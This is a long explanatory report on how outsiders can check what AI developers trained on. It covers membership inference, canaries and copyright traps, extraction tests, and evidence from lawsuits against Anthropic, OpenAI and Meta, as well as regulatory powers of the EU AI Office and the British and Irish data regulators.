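The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, found similar gaps before the large developers had published EU summaries. According to Orr's summary of the December 2025 edition, the composition of training data remained among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Crawlers were an exception. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the same index, gave Google the point for crawling because it names its crawlers and explains how sites can opt out. Like the Irish grades, the point rewards disclosure, not compliance. Developers already need to publish crawler names for robots.txt to work, so repeating them in a summary discloses little more.

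Orr thinks that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would be the wrong goal, because it would not explain why the developer included them or how anyone could contest the decision. People build datasets through improvised choices and later describe the process as if it had been orderly. Orr gives web crawlers as an example. Developers do not disclose how their crawlers find new pages or which pages they fetch first, and research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions.

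Knowing a developer's reasons would help people challenge its decisions, but outsiders can test stated reasons even less than they can test a list of domains. A developer could say that it chose sites for their quality, and nobody could check whether that was the real motive. Orr's point about crawlers does matter for an audit, though. If a site that barred GPTBot is missing from a developer's list of domains, the developer may have respected the opt-out, or its crawler may never have found the site. To tell which, an auditor would need either to know how the crawler chooses pages or to compare the site with similar ones that did not opt out.

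## Tests on the trained model

Outsiders cannot check most of what developers write about their training data, but they can usually query the finished model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training repeatedly adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. This can have two effects that an auditor can look for. A text in the training data becomes somewhat more probable than it would otherwise be, and after enough repetitions the model may reproduce it word for word.

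### Scoring a single text

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on commercial classification services. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so a positive result could reveal that someone had been a patient.

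For language models, the basic score is the loss. For a text *x* of *n* tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, it is

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

The loss is 1.39 if the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1/4, and 0.69 if it gives every token a probability of 1/2. The auditor picks a threshold τ and concludes that the text was in the training data if *L*(*x*) < τ.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) points out that simple, predictable text can have a low loss even if the developer never used it. Other tests try to correct for this. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, and another, Min-K% Prob, considers only the least probable tokens. The most direct correction is to compare the model's loss on the text with that of a reference model trained without it. All of these tests need the model's token probabilities, which anyone can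 compute for an open model but many chatbots do not provide.

### Tests that detected the date

To check whether such a test works, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). They usually report the AUC, the chance that the test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

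Many early studies used Wikipedia articles from before the model's training as members and newer articles as non-members. Maini and colleagues found that Min-K% Prob had an AUC of about 0.7 on such a set, but only about 0.5 when members and non-members came from the same period. They then replaced the older articles with others of similar age that the developer had kept out of training. Neither group now contained any training data, but the AUC was still 0.7 because the test was detecting the age of the articles.

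*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. The texts inside and outside the training data were matched by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and text quality. A classifier that saw only the words of each text, without the model, scored 0.50, so vocabulary alone did not reveal which texts were in the training data. The best tests averaged 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups moved scores by up to 0.42. Larger models were easier to test up to 13 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model was no easier.

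### Estimating false accusations

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests would not solve the underlying problem. A newspaper that accuses a developer has to show how rarely its test would accuse a developer that had not used the article. In symbols, it needs the false-positive rate

FPR = Pr[*L*(*x*) < τ, given that the developer trained without *x*]

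Measuring this directly would mean training the model again, many times, without the article. Outsiders don't have the data or the budget. Researchers have proposed three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a fault in each:

- **Newer texts.** They differ from the article in date, so the test may detect that difference.
- **Texts from just before and just after the training cutoff.** They are more alike, but the announced cutoff may be inaccurate, and the developer may have collected this newspaper's pages a year earlier. The method also cannot test older articles.
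- **Unpublished drafts.** A draft differs from the finished article, and publication itself changes what other people write.

Publication can bias this comparison because other documents repeat details from the published text. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still give the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has pages about Harry Potter. An auditor comparing the two versions could wrongly conclude that the developer had used the novels.

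This argument holds for ordinary text and closed models, where outsiders cannot create the missing comparison. It does not settle how strong the evidence would be if they could.

### One document and a dozen

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, created that comparison for one small model. The Allen Institute had published the training data for OLMo 2 1B, including its order in training. The researchers repeated a late training stage of 50 billion tokens and replaced 0.135% of the tokens with test documents. They had matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose which document in each pair to include by coin flip. The institute's original run, which differed only in these documents, showed how the model would have turned out without them.

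The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents. Neither document in a pair had been in the earlier training data, and one of them was then inserted once. In 85.4% of the pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner, but the average difference was only about 2% per token and varied widely between documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the planned test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined version detected 8.8%. Both tests used the original run as the reference model, which a real auditor would not have. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6%.

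Suppose an auditor checks 20,000 documents, and the developer trained on 1,000 of them. At the 3.8% rate, the test correctly flags 38 documents and wrongly flags 190, so five out of six flags are false. It also misses 962 documents, so a negative result is almost no evidence that the developer respected an opt-out.

Some texts were easier to detect. With a threshold set for short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange alone, the test caught 52% of them. Repetition also helped, as the rates for scientific papers show:

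| Copies of each paper in training | Papers detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The rates for repeated papers are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs. Further training weakened the traces, and documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by its end. But the later training that turns a model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

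Pooling documents made the test far more powerful. With 13 matched pairs, it had an 80% chance of detecting that training had included the group, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with an earlier published version of the model.

These small numbers depend on the matched partners. After training, the model also assigned higher probability to papers from the research archive arXiv that the researchers never inserted, because the run had included many other arXiv papers. This increase was larger than the additional increase from inserting a paper. When the researchers compared 13 unused arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A developer that honored one journal's opt-out but trained on similar journals could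 fail such a test.

### Testing a whole collection

Maini and colleagues had proposed pooling evidence in this way under the name dataset inference. An author supplies published texts that the developer may have used, along with unpublished texts of the same kind. The method has three steps:

1. Divide both sets in half, and run many membership tests on the first half of each.
2. Fit a simple model that learns which combination of test scores best separates published from unpublished texts.
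3. Apply that combination to the remaining halves and check whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

Splitting the texts ensures that the method is not tested on the examples it was fitted to. With 1,000 passages, it detected every training set tested on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, with no false alarms. The significance level of 0.1 was lenient, since it allows one false accusation in ten, but the p-values for comparisons between unused texts were far above 0.1.

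Few authors have suitable unpublished texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a test on one author's blog posts in which posts held out at random still differed measurably from those used for training. An accuser could also supply unusual texts on purpose to make a developer look guilty. The paper proposes generating artificial texts in the author's style and then correcting for the remaining difference between real and artificial writing, so the verdict depends on how good that correction is.

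### The arithmetic of canaries

A publisher can avoid the problem of finding comparable texts by preparing them in advance. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting canaries drawn at random before publication. Suppose a newspaper writes down 1,000 equally likely strings, draws one, hides it in the code of an article and keeps the other 999 secret. Once a model comes out, an auditor computes its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the developer did not train on the published string, the chance that it comes first is

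1/1,000 = 0.1%

More generally, if the auditor counts any of the first *k* places among *N* strings as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. With 1,000 strings, accepting the first ten places would raise this limit to 1%.

The random draw makes this calculation valid. If training did not include the published string, the model would be the same whichever string the newspaper had drawn. The draw therefore had one chance in 1,000 of picking the string with the lowest loss. The auditor does not need to know why that string has the lowest loss, or anything else about the training data. It might, for example, look like a common product code. If an editor had instead picked a string by hand, they might have preferred one that looked like a product code, and the calculation would fail.

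The calculation also assumes that publishing the string does not affect other texts in the training data. Readers never see the string and it has no meaning, so it is unlikely to inspire articles or quotations, but a site that copies the whole page may copy the string too. A positive result therefore shows that the developer trained on the text, but not that its crawler took the text from the newspaper. This difference can change the outcome of an opt-out audit. A server that gives each crawler its own string, as in the chatbot experiment described earlier, could help narrow down how the text reached the developer.

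The number of tests also matters. If an auditor checks one canary against 20 unrelated models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. But if two separately drawn canaries each rank first among their own 1,000 strings, the probability of that happening by chance is one in a million.

### How often a trap must appear

A low false-positive rate does not ensure that a canary will be detected. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested this on CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted made-up passages, which they call copyright traps, into 7,500 public-domain books, with one trap per book. After training, they compared each trap's loss with its loss under another model, LLaMA-2 7B. The table gives the AUC:

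| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest traps with the most copies were reasonably detectable. A 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, about as much text as the average book in the collection. An AUC of 0.748 would still be weak evidence about any single book. Among the longest, most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

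Banaei and colleagues needed only eight copies to detect most papers, but they inserted whole papers late in training and had an almost identical model for comparison. Meeus and colleagues used short traps and compared against LLaMA-2, a much poorer reference. An outside auditor's position is closer to theirs.

Putting 1,000 copies of a passage in a novel would ruin it, but a news site could spread them across its articles in invisible page elements. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that the crawling software used by Common Crawl picks up such text. The copies must then survive the developer's data cleaning. Removing duplicate documents leaves the traps in place. Removing duplicate passages would delete most of them, but developers often skip this step because it takes a lot of computing. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly,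 to get past the removal of duplicate passages. It argues that a filter strict enough to remove human-sounding traps would also remove useful text, but leaves testing the many existing filters to future work.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest watermarking, in which a publisher's software subtly favours a secret, randomly chosen set of words throughout a text. A model trained on the text then becomes slightly more likely to use those words. Researchers have detected this effect when 5% of the training text carried the watermark, a far larger share than one publisher would supply to a large model.

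### Random strings that already exist

Canaries cannot help with text already published without them. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that much online text already contains random strings, such as shortened web addresses and hashes, which are codes programmers use to identify files. Because the rules for generating these strings are public, an auditor can create as many alternative strings as needed.

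The test compares each real identifier with 127 others generated in the same format and ranks all 128 by how likely they are to be training data. If the developer did not use the texts, each real identifier should be equally likely to land at any rank, so a concentration near the top is evidence of training. With 100 identifiers per collection and a significance level of 0.01, the test detected training in all 31 pairs of a model and a collection used to train it. It raised no false alarms in seven comparisons with unused collections. Seven comparisons are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, so confidence in the method comes mainly from the randomness of the identifiers.

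This is the best answer so far to the objection by Zhang and colleagues, at least for collections with enough identifiers. It works best for computer code and technical forums, since a novel or a newspaper article may contain no identifiers. The generated strings must also match the originals exactly. In one experiment, errors in details such as upper and lower case produced false positives.

Identifiers copied across sites also weaken the test. The hash of a popular program may appear on hundreds of sites, so a developer that trained on any of them could fail a test meant for one forum. An auditor would have to select identifiers that appear nowhere else, which requires searching the web as it was when the developer collected its data.

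### Reproduced passages

In extraction, an auditor prompts the model, often with the opening words of a text, and checks whether it continues with the original wording. If the model reproduces a long passage, the auditor doesn't need subtle statistics to infer that the model was trained on it. Plaintiffs in copyright cases have used this kind of evidence. The New York Times, for example, showed ChatGPT continuing one of its articles about Russian bounties on troops in Afghanistan.

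Zhang and colleagues explain that this evidence is stronger when more continuations would have been plausible. If an auditor tries *P* prompts, and *U* continuations are about equally likely in advance, a model trained without the passage has at most roughly a *P*/*U* chance of producing it. With 1,000 prompts and a million plausible continuations, that is 0.1%. There are far more than a million ways to continue a news report for several sentences, so the probability becomes negligible.

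The formula also shows which evidence is poor. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", this reveals nothing about its training data, because hardly any other continuation is plausible. The same is true if it repeats a code contained in the prompt. A correct summary of a book is weak evidence, because the model could have learned the plot from reviews. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for passages of about 50 tokens or more with unpredictable wording.

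Extraction cannot identify which copy of a text the developer used. A famous article may appear on many sites, some of which never opted out. Rarely copied texts would be better evidence about a particular site, but models are less likely to reproduce them. Failure to extract a passage therefore does not show that the developer left it out of the training data.

### Separating training from live retrieval

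Extraction needs only the model's text output, so auditors can use it on chatbots that hide their probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a way to test for a whole collection, also using only text output. The method excludes cases where the developer trained on less than half of the collection, which is likely if the developer filtered its data or removed some sites that had opted out.

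When a chatbot can search the web, however, a correct answer may come from a page it has just looked up, as was probably the case in the earlier canary experiment. An auditor has several ways to separate such retrieval from training:

- **Run the model offline.** This settles the matter, but only for models that anyone can download.
- **Switch off search.** Developers' programming interfaces usually allow this, though the auditor has to trust that no hidden retrieval takes place.
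- **Watch the server log.** A request that arrives just after the question points to live retrieval. The absence of a request does not rule it out, because a search engine may have supplied a stored copy.
- **Plant a second string after the model's release.** Unless the developer has since updated the model, its training cannot have included this string. If the chatbot repeats it, retrieval is taking place.

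Even a test without retrieval does not show when the developer collected a text, so it cannot establish whether an opt-out was already in force.

### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used a membership test to investigate whether OpenAI had trained on books from O'Reilly Media. OpenAI had no licensing agreement with O'Reilly Media, which publishes programming books. The publisher shows parts of each book free online, including the first 1,500 characters of every chapter, and keeps the rest behind a paywall.

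The test was a multiple-choice quiz. The researchers took paragraphs from 34 books and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three paraphrases of each. They asked OpenAI's models to pick the original from the four versions, repeating each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. The published settings include no search tool and limit the answer to a single token, so live retrieval is unlikely to explain the results.

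GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the original 78% of the time even for books published after its training cutoff in October 2023. Guessing would give 25%, so the model can often tell human writing from paraphrase without having trained on the book. The researchers therefore compared its scores on older and newer books:

| Model | AUC, paywalled text | AUC, public text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.64 |
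| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The 0.82 comes from only 19 older and five newer books. Of the 95 possible pairs of one older and one newer book, the older book had the higher score in about 78. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. When the researchers shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" at random, they got a result this high only 1.4% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this does not show that training was the cause, because the older books may differ from the newer ones in other ways.

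The early Wikipedia tests were flawed because they compared texts from different periods. The quiz reduces this problem because it sets each paragraph against paraphrases of itself rather than text from another year. Rosenblat and colleagues also point to GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff but scored near chance. That is some evidence against an effect of dates, though they concede that a smaller model may retain less of its training text.

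The researchers also moved the cutoff to false dates. Earlier dates gave weaker results than the true one, as expected if training was the cause, but some later dates gave stronger results. When they investigated, they found that two of the five "newer" books had been partly available as early releases before October 2023. If OpenAI trained on those chapters, counting the books as new made the measured difference too small. Removing one of the two raised GPT-4o's AUC for all text from 0.79 to 0.86, but left only three books that were certainly new.

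The study's most striking result, that GPT-4o recognised paywalled text better than public text, is also its least secure. The public samples are mostly chapter openings, which are written differently from the rest. When the researchers compared paragraphs on either side of the paywall in the same chapters, the public ones scored slightly higher (0.80 against 0.74), but the difference was not significant. They now report the overall gap without attributing it to the paywall.

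One of the three researchers, Tim O'Reilly, is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation provided part of the funding. The researchers published their code and scores but kept the full text of the books private for copyright reasons, so outsiders can check the calculations more easily than repeat the quiz.

The quiz makes it plausible that GPT-4o's training data included text from these books. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI got around the paywall, because all the books were in LibGen, a library of pirated works, and passages may also have reached OpenAI through quotations on other sites or through users who pasted them into ChatGPT. A larger sample of new books would strengthen the first conclusion, but establishing how OpenAI obtained the text would require OpenAI's records.

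## Court records, regulators' requests and investigative reporting

Plaintiffs in an American lawsuit can obtain a developer's internal records through discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Regulators can also demand records. Journalists have no such power, but they can interview people and search public archives that few site owners open.

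### Anthropic's book libraries

In August 2024 three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco. At the time, Anthropic publicly described its training data in a short passage in the documentation for its Claude 3 models. The passage listed public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, and data Anthropic had generated itself.

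Discovery produced a far more specific account, which Judge William Alsup set out in a June 2025 order. In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books. In June 2021 the company took at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen, and in July 2022 at least two million more from Pirate Library Mirror, a similar collection. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a central library and trained models on sets of books picked from it.

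The earlier documentation was vague rather than plainly false, since a pirate library that anyone can download is, in a loose sense, public information on the internet. Even with the full court record, an auditor would have found an omission, not a contradiction. The record also helps to interpret newer documentation. Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions "acquired physical texts" without details, and the order suggests that these are books bought in bulk and scanned.

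Alsup ruled that fair use covered training on the books and scanning the purchased copies, but not building a library from pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement came with a searchable list of titles, so authors could look up a particular book. No developer's training-data summary lets them do this. The list has far fewer entries than the seven million files downloaded, partly because many files were duplicates and partly because it includes only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office.

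The case established more firmly how Anthropic acquired the books than how it used them. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said as part of the settlement that it had not used pirated works to build any model it released. The settlement ended the case before a trial that might have tested that statement.

### Inspecting OpenAI's data

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it identified two of its training datasets only as "Books1" and "Books2". Authors who later sued the company suspected that the books came from pirate libraries. Court papers unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had stopped using both datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022. The company first said it had deleted them because they were no longer in use, and later argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages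 about deleting its copies of book data from LibGen.

A court can't order a company to produce a dataset that no longer exists. Internal messages may show where the books came from and why the company deleted them, but they are unlikely to establish whether the dataset included a particular title.

OpenAI let the plaintiffs' experts search the data that still existed, under strict conditions. In one of the authors' cases, the experts had to sign a confidentiality agreement and work in a secured room on a computer without internet access. For The New York Times and the Daily News, OpenAI set up virtual machines where the newspapers' experts could run their own searches. By the newspapers' count, their side spent more than 150 hours searching in November 2024.

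On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the folder structure and file names. The newspapers told the court that they could no longer use the recovered data to show where their articles had gone into the models. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data on purpose. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had asked for the configuration change that caused the problem, and that there was no reason to think any files were lost.

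Such an inspection comes closer to a full audit than any outside test, because the experts search the training data itself. But it relies on the defendant to provide all the relevant datasets and keep the machines working. And because the experts search for their own clients' works, even a complete search would reveal little about anyone else's.

### Who sues and what stays sealed

Lawsuits are a poor sample of AI training practices. American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue over it, and a case against a large developer costs millions. Newspapers, bestselling authors and music companies can afford this, but the owner of a hobby site usually can't. Plaintiffs also choose defendants that they already suspect and that can pay. Court cases therefore can't be used to calculate how many developers used pirated books, and a developer that no one has sued may have used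 them too.

The evidence also arrives late. Anthropic downloaded the LibGen files in June 2021, the public learned the details four years later, and the settlement became final after five years. By then Anthropic had released several generations of models.

Much of what the lawyers read stays confidential, since companies can ask the court to seal documents that contain trade secrets. Judges sometimes refuse. In a case that authors brought against Meta, the company asked to black out parts of internal discussions about using LibGen. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the request in January 2025 and wrote that its purpose was to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use. The unsealed documents described employees' doubts about downloading pirated books from company laptops. Outsiders learned of these doubts only because the judge ruled against Meta, and an earlier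 settlement would probably have kept them secret.

### Reddit's allegations

A complaint is weaker evidence than a court's findings, because the plaintiff writes it before anyone has tested the claims. Reddit has filed two such complaints over scraping.

In the first case, filed in June 2025, Reddit accuses Anthropic of taking users' comments to train Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson had said in July 2024 that the company's crawler had been blocking Reddit since May. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots accessed its site more than 100,000 times after that. Anthropic said it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself vigorously.

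Reddit's server log could show whether the alleged visits took place, if Reddit has ruled out impostors, but not whether Anthropic trained on the comments. As evidence of training, Reddit cites a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers named sections of Reddit as sources of good training text, but the paper predates the alleged visits by years.

In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab reported that none of the EU summaries it had found listed any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

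In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that collect web data: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleges that the three scraped its posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity bought such data from at least one of them. As a test, Reddit published a post that only Google's crawler could reach. Reddit says the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

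Perplexity answered that it does not train foundation models and that it summarises and cites Reddit discussions, as people do when they share links. SerpApi said it strongly disagreed with the allegations, and Oxylabs said no company should claim ownership of public data that is not its own. The three companies largely did not address Reddit's test. If Reddit describes the test correctly, the post reached Perplexity through Google's copy, which is consistent with the 2026 canary experiment that traced text in Perplexity's answers to Googlebot. But the test concerns live answers, so Perplexity's statement about training could also be true.

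### Common Crawl and the paywalls

In November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation of Common Crawl by the journalist Alex Reisner. Common Crawl had declared that it collects freely available pages and does not go behind paywalls. Reisner searched its archives and found large numbers of complete articles from newspapers and magazines that charge for access.

On many news sites, the server sends the whole article to every visitor, and a script in the browser then hides the text if the reader isn't a subscriber. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, saves what the server sends and never runs the script, so the archive holds the full article.

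Common Crawl replied that CCBot collects only publicly accessible pages, does not log in to websites and uses no method designed to evade restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because the archive can hold text that publishers meant to sell even if the crawler bypassed nothing to collect it. Whether this is a mismatch depends on whether "behind a paywall" describes how the server is set up or what an ordinary reader can see. The AI Accountability Lab's summary of the article, that Common Crawl ignores paywalls and blocks, does not make this distinction.

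Reisner's findings on removal are harder to reconcile with what Common Crawl had told publishers. The New York Times asked it to take down its articles in 2023, and a Danish association of rights holders made a similar request in 2024. Common Crawl told the Danish group that the removal was 50% complete, and later gave higher figures. But Reisner found no sign that anyone had modified the archived content since 2016. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told him the file format is meant to be immutable, so nothing can be deleted from the files.

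Reisner also found that the search tool on Common Crawl's website reported no captures for some publishers whose articles were in the archives. An auditor who relied on the tool would wrongly clear every developer that trained on those archives of using those publishers' articles. Unlike sealed evidence in a lawsuit, the archive files are public, so anyone with enough storage can repeat Reisner's search.

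Even a successful removal would not affect copies that developers had already downloaded. According to the AI Accountability Lab, developers rarely say in their summaries what they do when a public source they use is taken down, as Books3 was in 2023 after a copyright complaint.

### Pages that arrive without a crawler

In most of these cases, the developer got the text from someone other than its publisher, so a site owner watching for GPTBot or ClaudeBot would not have noticed.

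| Route to the developer | Example | What the publisher's own log shows |
|---|---|---|
| public archive | Common Crawl | visits by CCBot, perhaps years earlier |
| scraped search results | Reddit's allegation against Perplexity | visits by Googlebot |
| pirate library | LibGen | nothing |
| purchased copies | printed books that Anthropic scanned | nothing |

An opt-out that names a developer's crawler does not cover any of these routes unless the developer also applies it to data from other sources. OpenAI states that it does this for public web datasets, and the Swiss team behind Apertus filtered old crawls to remove sites with opt-outs. But a filter based on web addresses will miss text that no longer carries its original address, such as a book in a pirate library or an article pasted into a forum.

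A developer that buys scraped data from an intermediary can also truthfully state that its own crawler obeys robots.txt, and the server logs will match. An auditor therefore has to ask about suppliers as well as crawlers. The EU template provides only some of this information, because it lets developers withhold some suppliers' names.

### The AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Office can ask about suppliers directly. Its powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) lists these powers, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news service Yicai, matches them to articles of the AI Act.

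| Article | What the AI Office can do | Possible use in an audit of training data |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | demand documents and information | compare a summary with the developer's internal records |
| 92 | evaluate a model and obtain access to it | run membership tests with token probabilities that the public cannot see |
| 93 | require corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model | make a developer correct its summary or its handling of opt-outs |
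| 101 | impose fines | penalise false or missing answers |

Article 91 is the most important provision here. The Act already requires most developers to keep technical documentation on where their training data came from and how they selected it, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The office could use these documents to find a source that a developer had left out of its public summary, without waiting for a lawsuit.

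The office also accepts complaints. According to 高, anyone can report a suspected violation, companies that build on a model can complain about its developer's documentation or copyright policy, and people who work with developers can report breaches confidentially. An employee who knows that a summary omits a dataset could provide evidence that outside tests would not.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, when it issued documents titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, received additional questions.

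Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describes two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect these models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain in detail how they comply with EU copyright rules.

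Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. In its first requests, the Commission was therefore pursuing missing answers rather than false ones. A developer that had published a vague summary and replied to the Commission's emails may not have received any copyright questions. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab had listed only 20 models without a summary, so the Commission either knew of more cases or wrote to many companies for failing to reply.

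Companies must by law provide the information. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request to a company that does not answer, and the company can be fined if it still does not respond. On 1 September, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies meet their obligations (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026).

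Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published any of the answers, and there is no report of a fine over training data. Either the requests or the start of enforcement three weeks earlier may have prompted some of the training-data summaries that developers have published since August.

### What the Commission will not verify

The European Commission (2026) confirms, in a document for the European Parliament, that the AI Office supervises and enforces the duties to publish a summary and to have a copyright policy. The Commission has also said that it will not check training data work by work. This limit comes from Recital 108 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, under which the AI Office should monitor these duties "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment of the training data" for copyright compliance.

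The recital, read narrowly, keeps the office from deciding whether a developer had the right to use a particular novel, which is a question for the courts. The recital does not clearly prevent the office from asking for a crawler's records and checking whether the developer listed the right domains, since this requires no judgement about any work. A developer could argue for a broader reading, under which the office may check only that a summary exists and covers each field. The office could then not find a false entry unless someone else exposed it.

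The legal rule for opt-outs is also unsettled. The Commission notes that the EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule in case C-250/25 on how to interpret the copyright exception for text and data mining. Until it does, the AI Office can more easily show that a developer ignored an opt-out signal than that the developer broke the law.

### Commitments to the British regulator

Data protection authorities have a different interest in training data, because web text contains names, addresses and other personal details. On 8 October 2026 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that ten companies had changed their practices or promised to. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

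The ICO expects developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, be open about it, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. Jameson finds in *Mind the gap* that these expectations are broadly in line with EU guidance but differ in practical detail and in the treatment of sensitive data. The companies have made three kinds of commitments, some of which are easier for outsiders to check than others.

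| Commitment | What an outsider can check | What only the company or the ICO can check |
|---|---|---|
| clearer information about training | whether the privacy notice changed, by comparing dated copies | whether the notice is accurate |
| better ways to exercise rights | whether a test request gets an answer, and how quickly | whether the company removed the data |
| tougher assessments of safeguards | very little, unless the company publishes them | the assessments and the tests behind them |

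Poireault reports the commitments by kind rather than by company. An auditor would need to know which company promised a change, and by when, before calling its absence a broken promise.

Even a company that keeps its word may be unable to fulfil some requests. According to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, the ICO accepts that removing a person's details from a model already trained on them remains an open problem. A company could delete the details from its dataset and confirm the deletion while the model still reproduced them. Researchers could detect some such cases by extracting the details from the model.

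The ICO says it is monitoring progress and will intervene where companies expose people to avoidable harm. It has opened formal investigations into X and xAI over the use of personal data in the Grok system and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and video. Those investigations could produce records about training, but the ICO did not name training as their focus in its announcement.

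### Supervision in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU privacy regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss new products with the regulator before launch, and the regulator recommends changes. This supervision is separate from its formal inquiries.

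The main advantage of showing a regulator the plans beforehand is that it can object before the developer uses the data, whereas a court learns about a dataset years after training. Companies may also speak more openly when they do not expect a penalty. However, the report is of little use to an outside audit, because it counts engagements by year and technology and ranks the most common legal issues, and these totals cannot be compared with any one company's declaration.

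The regulator can also go to court when persuasion fails. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and later made the commitment permanent. The commitment is specific enough to audit because it covers a particular company, type of data and period. An audit would require X's training records, which the regulator can demand but the people who wrote the posts cannot.

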